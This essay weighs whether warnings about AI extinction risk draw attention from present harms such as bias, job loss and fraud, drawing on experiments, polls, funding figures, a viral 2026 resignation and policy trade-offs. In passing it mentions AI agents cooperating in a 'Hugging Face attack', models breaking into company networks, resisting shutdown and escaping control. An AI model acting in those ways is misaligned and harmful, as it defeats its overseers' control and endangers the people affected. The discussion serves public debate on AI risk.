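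In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) tested the argument that concern about extinction draws attention from present harms step by step and found it largely unsupported. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so he has a stake in the answer. He and his co-authors concede that some trade-offs are real. For instance, someone worried about discrimination may want developers to remove biased material from training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this would achieve nothing.

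### Experiments on public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best evidence about ordinary readers. It reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five short news items about AI's existential risks. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the items would differ in content but not in tone.

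Participants then rated different harms from AI. The table shows how ratings by people who had read about existential risk differed from the control group's. A result is "unclear" if it could easily be due to chance, given how many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested.

| Rating | First measurement | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
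| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, unclear |
| Seriousness of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, unclear |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, unclear | +0.07, unclear |

Only one of the ratings of immediate harm showed the fall expected if extinction stories distracted people, and that fall did not reappear in the repeat. The repeat's figures imply a true effect between about −0.2 and +0.4, so a large drop is unlikely but a small one is possible. In the June experiment, participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

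This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or job loss. But participants did not have to choose between dangers and could rate all of them highly. Reading five headlines once is also a poor substitute for years of news coverage. And the experiments tested readers, not the editors, officials and donors who decide what gets time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but considers the question open for funding, expertise and regulation.

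### Laws, searches and grants

Swoboda and colleagues argue that institutions did not stop addressing present harms, and much of their evidence dates from 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 followed months of headlines about extinction, and it covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the dangers of the most powerful models. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a setback for both causes. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several laws on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk, then signed a milder version in 2025.

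The British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 fits the complaint better. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international talks and national governments were already handling present harms. That division of work is reasonable if those talks and governments actually address those harms.

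Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose after the warnings of spring 2023. A simple statistical model that tries to separate the effect of interest in extinction from that of general interest in AI finds no clear effect for most topics. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their usual variation, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by the same amount. But the model assumes that only general interest in AI affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely, and people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI.

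Funders continued to support work on AI's present harms in 2023. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for such work.

These figures cover only the first months after the warnings, and foundations can take longer than that to change direction. They also can't show how much critics of present harms would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. ChatGPT made every AI issue more prominent, so funding for work on bias could have grown and still been smaller than it would otherwise have been. The $336 million from Open Philanthropy shows that concern about extinction has rich backers, but if they would otherwise have spent the money on malaria or pandemics, it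 didn't come at the expense of work on biased software.

### Whether the warnings serve the industry

In *The death of humanity*, published in Fortune, Messer (2026) writes that everyone selling the extinction story "is selling you something". He instead promises readers "the most magical age in human history", a promise that is also useful for selling AI.

Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was spreading. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. They also point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. In 2024, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety problems to regulators, which would be odd for a company that wanted to advertise danger. But a company might welcome vague talk about how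 powerful its technology is and still want to suppress a specific complaint about its conduct.

If the warnings are marketing aimed at the public, they don't seem to be working. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons have an unfavourable view of the big AI companies. *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* (Gardels, 2026) argues that executives who admit the danger make people more afraid. Investors may react differently, since they may take a warning of danger as a sign that the technology is powerful. Neither the polls nor the investment figures can show whether a warning raises a company's value.

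Loi and colleagues are less convincing when they suggest extinction is a safe topic for companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, which would outlaw what the leading companies are trying to build. Executives also talk about nearer dangers. In 2025 Amodei warned that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level jobs and push unemployment to 20%. He probably wouldn't have said this if he wanted to draw attention away from job loss.

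Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, accuses AI researchers of bad judgement rather than salesmanship. He calls them zealous people in an echo chamber, and recalls that in 2019 Amodei and others at OpenAI thought GPT-2, which is weak by today's standards, too dangerous to release. His criticism is a fair reason to demand arguments and not just credentials. It doesn't show that the warnings are wrong now, when models can break into company networks, and it has little to do with whether the warnings distract anyone from present harms.

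### September 2026

The warnings of September 2026 tested the distraction claim on a much larger scale than any experiment could. On 8 September Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the posts had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as the post in which Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, resigned from OpenAI. A view only means that a post appeared on a screen, so far fewer people will have read the posts carefully.

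The story grew when Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, responded. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that he called Coxon correct and said Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under control. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* notes that many people saw his post as either a terrible blunder or deliberate "fear marketing", because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

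Ball complains that journalists hardly questioned any of this. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might kill everyone, he pointed to the Hugging Face attack, and few reporters asked Hubinger where his 10% came from. Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that the figure was "not unreasonable", and Ball writes that the stunned presenter could only reply "Wow. Oh my god." In *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, Semafor's technology editor Albergotti (2026) warned that people who blindly believe such claims will miss real risks, such as the disruption of work and society.

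Concern about extinction has also taken some of Congress's attention. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate backed the same safety bill. Sanders invited senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Congress had passed no such safety law by early December.

It is much less clear that present harms lost attention. Showing this would require counting news stories, hearings and bills about fraud, bias or jobs before and after 8 September, and allowing for other events. Ball offers no such count. Axios notes that Americans were already turning against AI because of jobs, electricity bills and data centres, and a post on X would not end those grievances.

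Fear of extinction was already common in October 2025, when YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults and 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45% to 44%. Two dates are too few to tell how much of the rise Coxon caused, and the figures don't show whether the same liberals now worry less about discrimination. They do suggest that the subject is becoming partisan, which could make a law harder to pass.

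### What moves people to act

In the October 2025 survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Most Americans who fear that AI will destroy humanity have not joined a campaign about it. If talk of extinction rarely moves people to act, it may also divert little of their political energy from present harms.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested this the same month with 1,063 Americans in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each message appeared about 3,500 times. A message picked equally often as most and least likely to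 prompt action would score about zero.

Of the six themes, jobs scored highest, children also scored well, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was worst or second worst with most groups, but fourth with people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They say they have not tested these explanations for AI.

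Participants had to choose between messages, unlike in the ratings that Hoes and Gilardi collected, but a low score could mean either that a message was weak or that it was strong and faced stronger competition. Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. A single line about an AI therapist sharply lowered the mental health score. Participants said what would move them but did not have to do anything, and a test of slogans couldn't predict the response to Coxon, who made an abstract danger into a story about a person by giving up a job.

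Even so, the results count against the distraction argument. Because extinction comes last when people must choose, concern about it is unlikely to distract the public from jobs and children. It could still distract officials and donors, since a choice of slogans doesn't show how they set priorities.

Trippenbach and colleagues want to reduce catastrophic risk and conclude that campaigners should talk about present harms first. They point to Google searches about AI regulation, which were close to zero until August 2025, when news spread that 16-year-old Adam Raine had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. If campaigners follow this advice, concern about extinction will bring more attention to present harms. Critics may reasonably ask how long that attention will last if its real purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk.

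### The opposite complaint

People who fear extinction can make the reverse complaint, that a focus on present harms leaves too little preparation for larger ones. *Big bang, low bar* is a reply to a June 2023 *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. Its title sums up the principle that the bigger the possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before it deserves attention.

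In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) writes that he used to think young people who devoted their careers to rogue AI were wasting their talent. He changed his mind because the critics he trusted kept predicting that AI would stop improving, while people whose views sounded insane kept being right. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who still calls AI a hoax. But many people who work on present harms never called it one, and a biased hiring system does more damage if companies find it useful enough to buy. Kokotajlo's forecasts also show that someone can be right about AI's capabilities and wrong about their effects.

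The evidence that worries about AI don't compete also counts against this complaint. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that concern about one danger generally supports concern about the others. If that is right, campaigns against deepfakes and work on extinction risk don't prevent each other.

The two complaints differ in an important way, because society can learn from a faulty program but not from extinction. If a program wrongly refuses people loans, a court can order compensation and the bank can fix the program, though that is poor consolation for someone who has already lost a home. Any preparation for extinction has to come beforehand, while people still disagree about the danger, so it is easy to put off.

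Some critics reply that extinction needs no special preparation, because governments could prevent it by addressing ordinary human failings such as carelessness, greed and weak regulation. Swoboda and colleagues agree that this would reduce many risks, but add that people may have to study the worst cases to find out which failings matter most. The Hugging Face attack is a good example, because it would have been hard to know how carefully to isolate agents from each other without first imagining that they might cooperate.

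### Where the two aims meet and where they conflict

Several policies serve both aims. Trippenbach and colleagues list safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability, transparency rules and whistleblower protection. Adam Raine's death has already led to a lawsuit. Clear liability rules could help families in such cases, as well as companies hacked by someone else's AI agents. An auditor with the right to see internal records could ask how a model talks to unhappy teenagers and how its developer keeps agents off the internet.

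These policies overlap more in the institutions they rely on than in what they require. A test for bias doesn't measure whether a model would resist being switched off, so somebody still has to design and pay for both tests. Trippenbach and colleagues also warn that politicians might respond to a tragedy with only an age limit or parental controls, which would do nothing about the larger dangers.

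Other policies force a choice:

- **Which systems a law covers.** A law limited to the largest models would catch those most likely to escape control, but miss a small program that rejects job applicants unfairly. Newsom gave a similar reason for his 2024 veto. A law that covered every program would spread inspectors thinly.
- **How to use scarce experts.** If a regulator has 50 engineers and sends 40 to test frontier models for hacking, only ten are left to examine software used by banks, employers and the police.
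- **Whether to allow open models.** Outsiders can study a downloadable model for bias, and small companies can use it without depending on a giant. But nobody can recall it if it turns out to be dangerous.

Banning superintelligence and strictly regulating today's hiring software would take separate laws, because neither law would address the other problem. Legislators could pass both, but they would have to find time for each.
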